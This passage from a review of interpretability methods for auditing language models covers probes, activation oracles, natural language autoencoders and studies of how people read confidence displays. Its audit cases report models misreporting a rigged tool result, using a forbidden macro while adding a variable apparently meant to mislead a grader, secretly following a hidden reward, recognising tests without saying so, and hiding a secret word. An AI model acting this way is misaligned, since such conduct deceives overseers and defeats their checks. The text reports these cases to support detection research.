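A feature can also serve as a detector. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) added classifiers trained on features to a set of ordinary methods trained on activations, and found no average improvement with scarce training data (2 to 1,024 examples), unbalanced classes or wrong labels. The paper concludes that the features underperformed the simpler baselines in these conditions, although they might seem to need fewer labelled examples than a probe because the autoencoder has already separated the concepts.

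*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) starts from findings that linear probes do better than autoencoder features on data unlike the training data. Barez and colleagues recommend supervised methods such as probes when the auditor already knows which behaviour to look for, and consider autoencoders better for discovering which features exist. A probe is therefore the better starting point for an auditor who can label examples. An auditor without labels can browse autoencoder features for properties to test.

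### When the text differs from the training examples

Probes can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* trained probes on some pairs of concepts and tested them on a new pairing of the same concepts. The probes failed when the activations represented more concepts than they had dimensions.

The invented dictionary above shows how this can happen. A probe for "capital city" could learn to distinguish (4, 3) from activations for "city" or "government" alone. But a text that mentions a city and, separately, a government could also produce (4, 3), which would cause a false alarm. The autoencoder would make the same mistake, since its penalty favours the explanation with one feature.

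Gulati and Wunder measured a larger change by training their probe on one set of maths problems and testing it on the other. In all six cases, its AUROC was 0.04 to 0.27 lower than that of a probe trained on problems from the test set's source. In five of the six, the token probability of the model's own verdict did better than the transferred probe. The two sets also differed in the numerical precision of the models' weights and the maximum answer length, so the change of problems may not explain the whole drop.

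The worst case was Llama's probe when trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH. Its AUROC fell to 0.595, compared with 0.696 for token probability. A simple classifier that used seven surface measures, such as answer length and number of digits, reached 0.771 after the same transfer. Gulati and Wunder also tried removing from the activations everything that those measures could predict, so that the probe couldn't rely on them. This lowered the AUROC to 0.448, which is below chance. The relation between the surface measures and the activations may have changed between the two datasets, in which case the correction would have added errors.

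Gulati and Wunder therefore advise retesting a probe on labelled answers whenever the model, the task or the settings change. They recommend using the verdict's token probability instead if an auditor has no such labels.

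## Tools that describe activations in sentences

An activation verbalizer writes new sentences about each activation, so it can describe ideas that no single token or fixed feature label covers. An auditor can read the result without special training. But a verbalizer is a language model and can write fluent sentences that the activation doesn't support.

The two main kinds of tool are activation oracles, which answer an auditor's questions about an activation, and natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation without being given a question.

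### Activation oracles

An activation oracle takes an activation and answers questions about it, such as "What language is this text in?" Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on a varied set of tasks and report in *Activation Oracles* that the oracles matched or exceeded existing methods on auditing benchmarks.

Training an oracle requires activations paired with questions whose answers researchers already know. One source is conversations that begin with an instruction, such as telling the model to talk about quantum mechanics. Researchers can record activations from later in the conversation and train the oracle to answer questions about the topic. They can also use activations from ordinary text and train the oracle to reproduce up to 50 of the tokens that came before the activation.

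In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained oracles with a simple version of this recipe and found two weaknesses. Rewording a question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. The oracles also confidently made things up. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle wrote about how memorable a brand name was.

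The question can also suggest its own answer. If an auditor asks whether the model represented the user as Russian, an oracle can answer "yes" without using the activation. An NLA gets no such hint, so a mention of Russian in its output is stronger evidence.

### How a natural language autoencoder learns

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, each made from a copy of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, called an explanation, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. The English text takes the place of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out.

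To feed an activation to the verbalizer, the software writes a fixed prompt with a placeholder token and replaces the placeholder's embedding with the activation. The reconstructor is a copy of the model cut off after the layer that the activation came from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the pair in these steps:

1. Cut passages of text at random points and record the activation at the last token, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers.
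2. Ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features of each passage that a language model would use to predict what comes next.
3. Train the verbalizer to write this list from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list.
4. For new activations, let the verbalizer write explanations and the reconstructor rebuild the activations from them.
5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce its error, and reward the verbalizer for explanations that lead to a small error.
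6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 many times.

Steps 4 to 6 minimise the reconstruction loss

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the explanation and AR(z) is the rebuilt activation. All activations are first scaled to a length of 1. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstructions are no better than guessing h̄ every time, and an FVE of 1 means they are perfect. Suppose an activation is (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6). The squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If that were the average error, and activations had an average squared distance of 0.4 from h̄, the FVE would be 1 − 0.08/0.4 = 0.8.

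The FVE was typically 0.3–0.4 after step 3 and 0.6–0.8 at the end of training, so even a fully trained NLA typically leaves 20–40% of the variance unexplained.

Nothing in the loss requires the text to be readable or true, so the verbalizer could in principle develop a code that only the reconstructor can decode. In early runs without steps 2 and 3, some explanations became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The first stage prevents this by starting the verbalizer with readable text, and a penalty on the KL divergence from that starting point discourages drift. To check for a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the finished explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

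In the first stage, the verbalizer learns from Claude's guesses about what a model might be processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

### Cases from the Claude audits

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, a user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

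The NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer, 491, before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model wrote the misreported result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this as a sign that the model registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

They then checked the account with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the original problem. The tool's result influenced the final number, but the earlier answer influenced it more. The graph supports the explanation of where 491 came from. It doesn't test what the mentions of deception mean, so that part of the account depends on the NLA alone.

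In another case, the explanations helped researchers find a fault in the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation where the model answered in Russian, the explanations mentioned Russian well before the prompt mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five conversations, each answered in a different language, the explanations repeatedly named the language of the coming reply and almost never named other foreign languages. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

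The audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, produced more worrying explanations. During training, the model had to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and added the variable "No_macro_used=True". The explanations of its activations described the variable as a way to mislead a presumed grader, though the model wrote nothing about a grader or about misleading one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this sort of reasoning in a toy test on Opus 4.6. A user asked for an odd number, while the hidden instructions contained code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanations, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two rebuilt activations. This produced more odd answers than steering with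 a random vector of the same kind, even though the edit didn't mention odd numbers. The explanation had therefore captured something that affected the answer. The behaviour was fragile and apparently couldn't be reproduced through Anthropic's public API.

A similar edit to a rhyme was less conclusive. The explanations indicated that Opus 4.6 was planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit words in the explanations with mouse words. Steering with the resulting vector worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. The vector may have made the word "mouse" more likely directly, without changing a plan.

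### Measuring unspoken test awareness

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Auditors can search its written reasoning for signs that it recognises the test, but the model may not write this down. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer, the model declined and didn't mention being tested, but one NLA explanation of its activations contained the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

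To measure such signs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript's responses and generated an explanation for each token. A grading model then labeled whether each explanation referred to a test, and one positive label was enough to flag the transcript. The model's labels matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations.

The measure flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the measure flagged 26% of transcripts on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding, and under 1% on ordinary conversations from claude.ai.

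The measure flagged two of the 50 internal coding transcripts used as controls (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat 4% as an approximate noise floor. But with only 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 14%, so an evaluation with a flag rate just above 5% may not differ from the controls.

Nobody can observe directly whether a model "believes" it is in a test. The researchers therefore made three changes that should raise or lower that belief and checked whether the measure followed:

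- They compared evaluations with real use. The measure was generally higher on the evaluations.
- They steered the model towards or away from test awareness, using a vector from prompts that did or didn't mention testing. On all six evaluations, the measure rose with positive steering and fell with negative steering.
- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

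These results support using the measure to compare evaluations or versions of a prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that it isn't calibrated, so a figure of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The figure also rises with the number of tokens read. If each explanation independently had a 0.5% chance of a positive grade, reading 50 tokens would flag 22% of transcripts and reading 100 would flag 39%.

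The measure can also miss awareness that the model expresses openly. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than a search of the model's written output. Random sampling often skipped the short passage where the model mentioned a test, but the explanations for neighbouring tokens didn't mention a test either. A low figure is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't recognised a test.

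### Where explanations go wrong

NLAs regularly confabulate. For the couplet about the rabbit, one explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. An auditor can catch such errors by comparing the explanation with the prompt, but can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way, and false ones may look just as convincing.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a language model to extract checkable claims from Opus 4.6 explanations and compare them with the input. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA identified the subject but named a source, "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage didn't mention. Most false claims were still related to the input.

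Claims that recurred across tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers tested this by generating explanations for the last ten tokens of each text and counting how often each claim about the final token also appeared at the earlier ones. Anthropic advises reading explanations for their themes, giving little weight to any single claim, and looking for support from another method.

One possible automatic test of a claim is to delete it from the explanation and see whether the reconstructor's rebuilt activation gets worse, as it should if the claim is true. On average, deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to judge individual claims. Deleting a false claim on the right subject also did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. For example, naming the wrong Korean source still helps the reconstructor produce an activation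 for a text about Korean history, so training can reward the mistake.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A judging model split each explanation into claims and checked them against the text up to the activation. In all four NLAs, more than 75% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. For a sentence giving the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one explanation correctly described a statement about a person's real name but gave the wrong names, "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

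This measure is strict because a claim about what the model is about to write may describe the activation correctly but have no support in the earlier text. An explanation alone also gave a language model enough information to pick the true continuation of the text from ten options 97–99% of the time.

A high FVE doesn't guarantee that an NLA's explanation is accurate. Lek and colleagues also retrained NLAs on three open models and found that confabulation rose as the FVE improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate in their Claude NLAs. The two teams used different models and judges, so the disagreement is unresolved, but neither found that better reconstruction made the claims more accurate. Lek and colleagues also cite Zhang and Turner, who found that NLAs with different starting points reached similar reconstruction accuracy but gave explanations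 that differed in plausibility.

### Attempts to reduce confabulation

Lek and colleagues suspect that the reconstruction loss is part of the problem because it doesn't reward some useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). Without an explanation, any single guess of length 1 has an average squared error of 2. If an explanation rules out the last two, guessing either of the others gives an error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half. The average is still 2, so the explanation earns no extra reward even though it halves the possibilities.

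Flow-NLA instead gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor uses the explanation to help remove the noise. If the noisy copy is (0.5, 0.6), it could have come from (1, 0) or (0, 1). An explanation that rules out (0, 1) now helps, so the verbalizer gets a reward for it. The table shows the percentage of claims that were unsupported or contradicted.

| Model | NLA released by Anthropic | NLA retrained by Lek and colleagues | Flow-NLA |
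|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3 | 72.8 |

Flow-NLA reduced confabulation without much loss of useful information, but most of its claims still had no support in the text.

Activation oracles have improved less. *Building Better Activation Oracles* changed the training data to use text the target model wrote and to avoid questions an oracle could answer by guessing the surrounding text. The paper reports modest but significant reductions in false and vague answers.

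*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) separates reading an activation from answering questions about it. In its method, AVPO, one model reconstructs the input text from an activation, and a second model answers the auditor's questions from the reconstruction alone, so the auditor can see what the answers are based on. To improve the reconstructions, the researchers generated eight for each activation and trained the first model to prefer those that preserved the input's meaning, names and numbers.

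In a test on 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, AVPO invented a patient name in 10% of cases, compared with 87–99% for three methods that answer questions directly. However, it mostly left names out and recovered the right one only 3% of the time. Its answers on the patient's sex were right 70% of the time, no better than guessing without the activation, while the other three methods were nearly always right. AVPO did better than the others at identifying the intent of harmful requests, scoring 0.77 against 0.54–0.66.

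Even a perfect version of AVPO would give an auditor the input text, which the auditor usually has already.

### The objection that verbalizers restate the input

An activation contains a lot of information about the text that produced it. A verbalizer could infer that text, draw its own conclusions from it, and attribute them to the model under study. The explanation would be plausible and perhaps correct, but the auditor could have got it by giving the transcript to another model.

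*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested this objection on two earlier methods. LatentQA trains a verbalizer to answer questions about activations, while Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model that has not been trained for the task. The questions were about facts such as the currency of a country named in the input. As a control, the same model answered from the input text without any activations. The table shows the share of correct answers.

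| Model | LatentQA | Patchscopes | Input text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Neither method did better than the control, so success on these questions doesn't show that a verbalizer extracts information beyond the input text. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained a model to rebuild the input from Llama's activations, then answered the questions from the rebuilt text. With activations from every token, this worked about as well as LatentQA on most of the six sets of questions, so the activations held enough of the input text for a verbalizer to answer from that text alone.

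A third experiment used facts that only one of the two models had been trained on. Li and colleagues trained the target model on biographies of invented people with invented attributes. The verbalizers, which hadn't been trained on the biographies, scored zero on every attribute. The researchers then trained only the verbalizer on the facts. A verbalizer that relied only on what the target had learned should again have scored zero, but LatentQA was right 12–45% of the time and Patchscopes 24–50%. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, but even those came from the verbalizer's own training.

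Activation oracles have a similar problem. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested whether oracles could explain why a reasoning model had changed course. A text-editing experiment suggested that the correct answers mostly repeated keywords near the activation. On topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle answered mostly from its own knowledge. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* adds that the oracle answered these questions more readily without any activation, perhaps because its training had weakened the model's refusals.

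Training by reconstruction doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev describes a method much like an NLA and observes that it rewards the verbalizer for text that puts the model in a similar state, even if the text doesn't explain what the activation means. Repeating the prompt would score well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites Chalnev's finding that the explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although simple probes were better at classifying the same activations. An explanation such as "A Korean chronicle that breaks off in the middle of a name" might identify one passage among 1,000 while describing only the passage.

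Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that an NLA can't copy the whole input, because its explanations have fewer than 500 tokens and it trains on activations from longer contexts. The verbalizer therefore can't reproduce long texts in full, but it could still summarize them and then add its own reasoning. The researchers accept that a verbalizer could in principle infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

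Their language-switching case is stronger evidence, because the explanations pointed to a cause that wasn't in the prompt and that the researchers later found in the training data. Activation oracles have also detected subtle steering before it affected the text. In both cases, the activations contained information that the transcript didn't show, so a verbalizer could be more useful than a careful reading of the transcript.

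### Models trained to hide a word

In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three copies of each of four open models to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever writing it. They then applied the released NLA verbalizers, which had been trained only on the original models, to all 12 copies.

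The main comparison gave every copy of a model the same four prompts, which asked for the secret but contained none of the three words. When reading a copy's activations, the verbalizers named that copy's own word at 12–25% of token positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. This difference must have come from the activations, because verbalizers that only restated the text should have mentioned each word equally often whichever copy they read.

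This result also answers the concern that a verbalizer reports its own knowledge, since the verbalizers had never learned which word each copy was hiding. An earlier test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't rule out that possibility. They built an NLA from a model organism that had learned about a fictitious Oxford study, and the NLA's explanations sometimes named the study. The study was absent from the NLA's training text, but the verbalizer started as a copy of the organism, so it could already have known about the study.

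In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of models with a hidden word and gave the difference to the verbalizer. This recovered the word for most of the models, and training the verbalizer further on such differences improved the results on models it hadn't seen.

Verbalizers found these words but scored zero on the invented people in Li and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different methods and tasks. "Moon" is an ordinary word in the verbalizer's vocabulary, and keeping it active throughout the conversation helps the fine-tuned model do its task. An invented attribute has no familiar name, and the model may not retrieve it until an answer requires it. The hidden-word test shows that a verbalizer can reveal a simple secret, but it is weaker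 evidence that one can reveal complex motives or reasoning, which an auditor can't score by looking for one word.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* found that a verbalizer built from a fine-tuned model could confidently fail to name the concept that the model had been trained on, while one built from the original model could still recover it. An auditor who suspects that fine-tuning has hidden something should therefore also try a verbalizer built from the original model.

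### Choosing which tokens to read

Even in the hidden-word test, most explanations didn't contain the secret. Reading every token also takes a lot of compute, because the Claude NLAs write about 500 tokens for each activation. A 10,000-token transcript would produce about 5 million tokens of explanation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to read in full.

Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million explanations to find out which positions were worth reading. They compared measures such as entropy, attention and the size of the activation with a simple classifier that used only each token's place in the chat, for example in the user's message or among the markers just before the reply. The classifier usually chose better positions, and it didn't require running the model.

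The table shows scores for reading only 5% of positions. A score of 1 means the partial reading finds at least one relevant explanation in as many transcripts as a complete reading would.

| What the auditor is looking for | Positions chosen by chat structure | Positions chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in the input | 0.995 | 0.761 |
| A hidden word | 0.958 | 0.594 |

On a set of lying and honest transcripts, where the evidence was more spread out, the classifier scored 0.813. It was trained on explanations that a judging model had marked as relevant, so an auditor investigating a new kind of problem would first need some labelled examples. The transcripts were also short, with typical lengths of 74 to 264 tokens.

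A single relevant explanation is weak evidence when so many claims are false. But when Torrielli and colleagues required three per transcript, the classifier's scores fell to 0.785 for planted instructions and 0.568 for hidden words. An auditor who uses repetition to filter out confabulation therefore has to read more than 5% of the positions.

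## How people read these displays

People can find a display helpful and still miss more errors with it than without it. Studies of readers therefore need to measure separately whether people find errors, whether they accept correct answers, how long they take, and how informed they feel. Someone who accepts every answer, for example, accepts all the correct ones and finishes quickly but finds no errors. Accepting wrong answers is called over-reliance, and rejecting correct ones is called under-reliance.

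### Confidence shown for answers, reasoning steps or words

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people in the United States eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o-mini. Half of the model's answers were wrong. Participants had to have a university degree, and none worked in medicine. Before answering each question yes or no, they could open the links in the model's answer or search the web.

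The researchers assigned 48 people to each of four displays. The first showed no confidence information. The second gave one score for the whole answer, and the third showed a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step. The model itself stated these scores. The fourth shaded each word red, using a darker shade when the word's tokens were less probable.

| Display | Accepted the answer when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong | Overall accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
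|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence information | 82.7% | 48.3% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| A score for each reasoning step | 82.0% | 48.1% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 42.7% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Shaded words made people agree with the model more often, in 73.0% of cases compared with 67.4% without confidence information (odds ratio 1.62). They accepted more right answers but also more wrong ones, so their accuracy hardly changed. The paper reports the drop in rejected wrong answers as 6 percentage points in one set of figures and 11 in another. There was no significant evidence that any display helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

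The proportion of wrong answers affects how such a result looks. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong and people accepted and rejected them at the rates in the table. Without confidence information, they would reject 24 wrong answers and 164 correct ones. With shaded words, they would reject 21 wrong answers and 108 correct ones. The accuracy of their decisions would rise from 81% to 86%, even though they would accept three more wrong answers.

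People who saw the reasoning diagram checked answers less, but the diagram did not affect their agreement with the answers. They opened links on 31.8% of questions and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 55.7% and 34.2% for people shown no confidence information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people may have used the diagram as a substitute for outside sources. Shaded words did not significantly change how much people checked, and people who saw them did not check wrong answers significantly more than right ones.

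The single score and the diagram lowered people's confidence in their own answers by 0.23 and 0.40 standard deviations, respectively. No display significantly changed the time people took, their trust in the system or how transparent they found it. Some people used the shaded words as an "attention guide", while others called them "visual noise".

The increase in agreement only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers tested many outcomes, so the result needs replication. They also designed the study to detect fairly large effects, so it could have missed a small change in accuracy. The study can't separate the effect of the level of detail from the effect of the method, because only the shaded words used token probabilities. Those probabilities were averaged within each word, which can hide a low probability for the first token. Better-calibrated scores might have had different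 effects.

### Highlighted code

An earlier study suggests that highlights in the right places can help people. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked 30 employees of a large technology company to correct three short Python programs written by OpenAI's Codex model. Each participant had up to ten minutes per program and used a different display for each.

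One display had no highlights, and another highlighted tokens with a probability below 0.694. The third highlighted tokens that programmers were likely to change. To find these, the researchers had asked six people to correct each program and marked the tokens at least four of them edited. The two kinds of highlighting covered almost the same amount of text, 205 and 203 characters.

| Average result | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
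|---|---|---|---|
| Time in minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Highlighted tokens that people changed | – | 26.1% | 64.7% |
| Workload (0–100) | 49.5 | 46.4 | 43.5 |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1–7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Highlighting low-probability tokens gave no benefit over a plain display on any of the study's measures. People finished almost a minute sooner with the other highlights than with the low-probability ones, and rated the other highlights more useful. The difference in tests passed looks large but was not statistically significant with only 30 participants.

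The programs show why the two displays differed. One converted numbers to base 7 but added an unwanted "0" to every result. The edit-based display highlighted only that "0", while the probability display highlighted correct keywords such as "class", "if" and "return". As in prose, a low probability often meant only that the model could have continued in several acceptable ways. In another program, the probability display did not highlight a function with the wrong name.

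The edit-based highlights came from people who had already corrected the same programs, an advantage no auditor would have with new code. The study therefore shows what well-placed highlights can do, but not how well an available tool performs.

Low-probability tokens can still be informative on average. *Enhancing Automated Program Repair via Faulty Token Localization and Quality-Aware Patch Refinement* (2025) cites research that found code tokens with high uncertainty were significantly more likely to be wrong. But if 10% of uncertain tokens were wrong, compared with 2% of other tokens, nine out of ten highlights would be false alarms. This kind of correlation can help software that ranks thousands of tokens but be too weak to guide someone reading one program.

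### Recognising machine-written text

GLTR's user test had a better result, but the tool's colours served a different purpose. Gehrmann and colleagues asked 35 students in a language-processing class to judge within 90 seconds whether texts were real. Each student judged five texts without colours, followed a short tutorial, and then judged five more with colours. In each round, two texts came from GPT-2, one from a newspaper's automatic reporting system and two from *The New York Times*.

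The students' accuracy rose from 54.2% without the colours to 72.3% with them. Three of the five texts were machine-written, so calling every text fake would have scored 60%. The round with colours always came second, so the tutorial and the practice may explain part of the gain. Only 42.1% of the students said the tool made them more accurate, and 37.1% said it helped them identify fakes faster, but the paper does not report measured times.

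GLTR's colours suited its task because GPT-2's text contained high-ranking words more often than human writing did. In the medical and programming studies, the link between low probability and error was much weaker. GLTR's result therefore doesn't show that similar colours help people find false statements.

Later research makes it hard to assume the same gain for newer models. The survey *Machine Generated Text* (2022) describes a study in which untrained people recognised GPT-3's text no better than chance. In another study, reviewers were right more than 70% of the time on the longest excerpts. People may therefore do better with longer texts even without colours. A new test of a display would need a control group that read texts of the same length without them.

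### Finding differences between sets of answers

Auditors often need to know how a new version of a model or prompt has changed the model's answers in general. *What's the Difference?* (2025) gave people two groups of model outputs and asked them to identify the differences, with and without a list of token patterns that distinguished the groups. With the list, people found true differences significantly more often, but they reported differences that weren't systematic only slightly less often.

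People also found the task significantly easier with the patterns. Their ratings of effort and of confidence in their answers improved only slightly, and not statistically significantly. Some people missed the main difference even when they had the patterns.

In an audit, false findings matter as much as missed ones, because a developer might spend weeks investigating a change that never happened. The researchers suggest that a tool could tell users when the listed patterns are the only significant differences. An auditor can also test a suspected difference on new outputs that weren't used to find it.

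### When specialists misread explanations

People who know how machine learning works can still trust a display too much. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied how data scientists used InterpretML and SHAP, two tools for explaining ordinary prediction models. InterpretML includes models that add up a separate effect for each input, and SHAP assigns each input a share of the prediction.

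The researchers first interviewed six data scientists to identify common problems in their work. They then watched 11 data scientists use the tools to look for such problems, and surveyed 197 more. Participants misunderstood what the tools were for. Some trusted and relied on them too much, while others used them too little.

These tools are much simpler than a lens or an activation verbalizer, and the people using them worked with data professionally. The study didn't cover language models or safety audits, so it doesn't measure how often auditors make the same mistake, but it shows that a technical background is not enough to prevent it. An auditor could make a similar mistake by treating an attention map as proof that a word caused an answer, or a feature's label as proof of what the model was computing.

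Ordinary users make similar mistakes. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier research, people who saw highlighted inputs systematically assumed that the model relied on the highlighted parts, even when it didn't. Attribution tools use similar shading.

### Making internal readings usable by non-experts

PatchLens is a browser tool for people without a background in AI research. It runs the logit lens and activation patching on open-weight models with up to 405 billion parameters. Lincroft and colleagues began the project with a workshop where 13 philosophy graduate students tried the logit lens in a programming notebook. Most were unfamiliar with heatmaps, and several had trouble connecting the heatmap grid with the model. They could find interesting predictions in a single prompt but did not know whether these reflected a general pattern.

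The researchers made several changes in response:

- Arrows connect the grid's cells to show how an activation passes through the layers. Selecting a cell highlights the earlier positions and layers that could have influenced it.
- To patch an activation, the user drags a cell from one prompt's grid onto another's. A third grid shows the new predictions and marks the cells that changed.
- Guided exercises use prompts that the researchers have already tested, because a badly chosen prompt often gives an unreadable result. Users can also enter their own.
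- Explanations of what each method can and cannot show appear beside the results.

PatchLens patches one layer and position at a time, so a changed answer does not show that the model stores the information only there. Researchers can use a patch that has no effect as evidence about where the information is, but beginners may misread it because they can't distinguish it from the result of a badly chosen prompt or a broken tool.

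A pilot with ten other students produced a usability score of 51.9 out of 100, well below the usual benchmark of 68. The researchers added a walkthrough and clearer labels, then randomly assigned 61 non-experts to use either PatchLens (32 people) or Transformer Explainer (29 people), an interactive guide to how a transformer works.

| Outcome | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on a 13-question test | 7.44 | 8.66 |
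| Self-rated understanding (1–5) | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Median mental demand (0–10) | 7 | 8 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Usability (0–100) | 59.1 | Also below 68 |

The knowledge comparison was inconclusive, with a 95% interval for the difference that ran from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more. A quarter of the gap came from one question that used the term "weights", which PatchLens's exercises did not teach. The lower mental demand was a clearer result. The use of original prompts also differed sharply, but PatchLens shows nothing until the user enters a prompt, while Transformer Explainer starts with one.

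PatchLens users rated their understanding slightly higher than the other group, although they answered fewer questions correctly. Their self-ratings exceeded their test scores on six of the nine topics, compared with one for the other group. One of their three weakest topics was the difference between a model being confident and being correct, which is the distinction an auditor has to make. Each topic had only one to three questions, so these topic-level results are tentative.

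The study tested participants' knowledge of how language models work but did not ask them to find a fault in one. It shows that non-experts can run these experiments with guidance, but not that they can use them to audit a model. Lucas and colleagues cite research showing that explanation tools often explain how a model works when users need to know whether they can trust a particular output.

### What applies to trained auditors

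Some of these findings are about the displays and should hold for any reader. If low-probability highlights fall on correct code and miss a wrong function name, an expert will see the same misplaced highlights as anyone else. The programmers had relevant skills and could run tests, but those highlights still didn't help them. An auditor might learn to ignore common false alarms, but the display won't help them find errors it doesn't mark.

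The increase in agreement may not carry over to auditing. In the medical experiment, people had to accept or reject answers on a subject they didn't know, whereas an auditor is looking for faults and may work with a specialist in the field. On the other hand, auditors may read hundreds of answers, most of them correct, and could become less careful over time, which an experiment with eight questions can't measure.

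Auditors may also check less, but an audit team can set rules that ordinary users don't have. It can require reviewers to check certain claims against a source whatever their colour, and to record a first judgement before they see any confidence scores. The participants in the medical experiment had no such rules. Comparing the reviewers' judgements before and after they see the scores would show whether the scores helped them find errors or only made them more likely to agree with the model.

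The wording of a model's uncertainty can also affect how much people rely on it. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a study in which answers that began "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a model when it was wrong, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty was less effective. But people who relied less on every answer would also reject more correct ones, so a test of any warning should count both the wrong answers people accept and the correct answers they reject.

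Training can have the same side effect. Lincroft and colleagues describe a study by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson on how ChatGPT works, including its limitations, made people ignore its correct recommendations more often and did not stop them from following wrong ones. In another study, by Clerc and colleagues, a two-hour workshop made students more accurate at judging a model's responses. Because the results conflict, an audit team should test its own training by giving reviewers a mix of answers it knows to be right or wrong.

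## How to check a single reading

An auditor who sees something suspicious in a display can take six steps before reporting it: state the claim, repeat the reading, run controls, seek a second method, intervene, and predict new cases.

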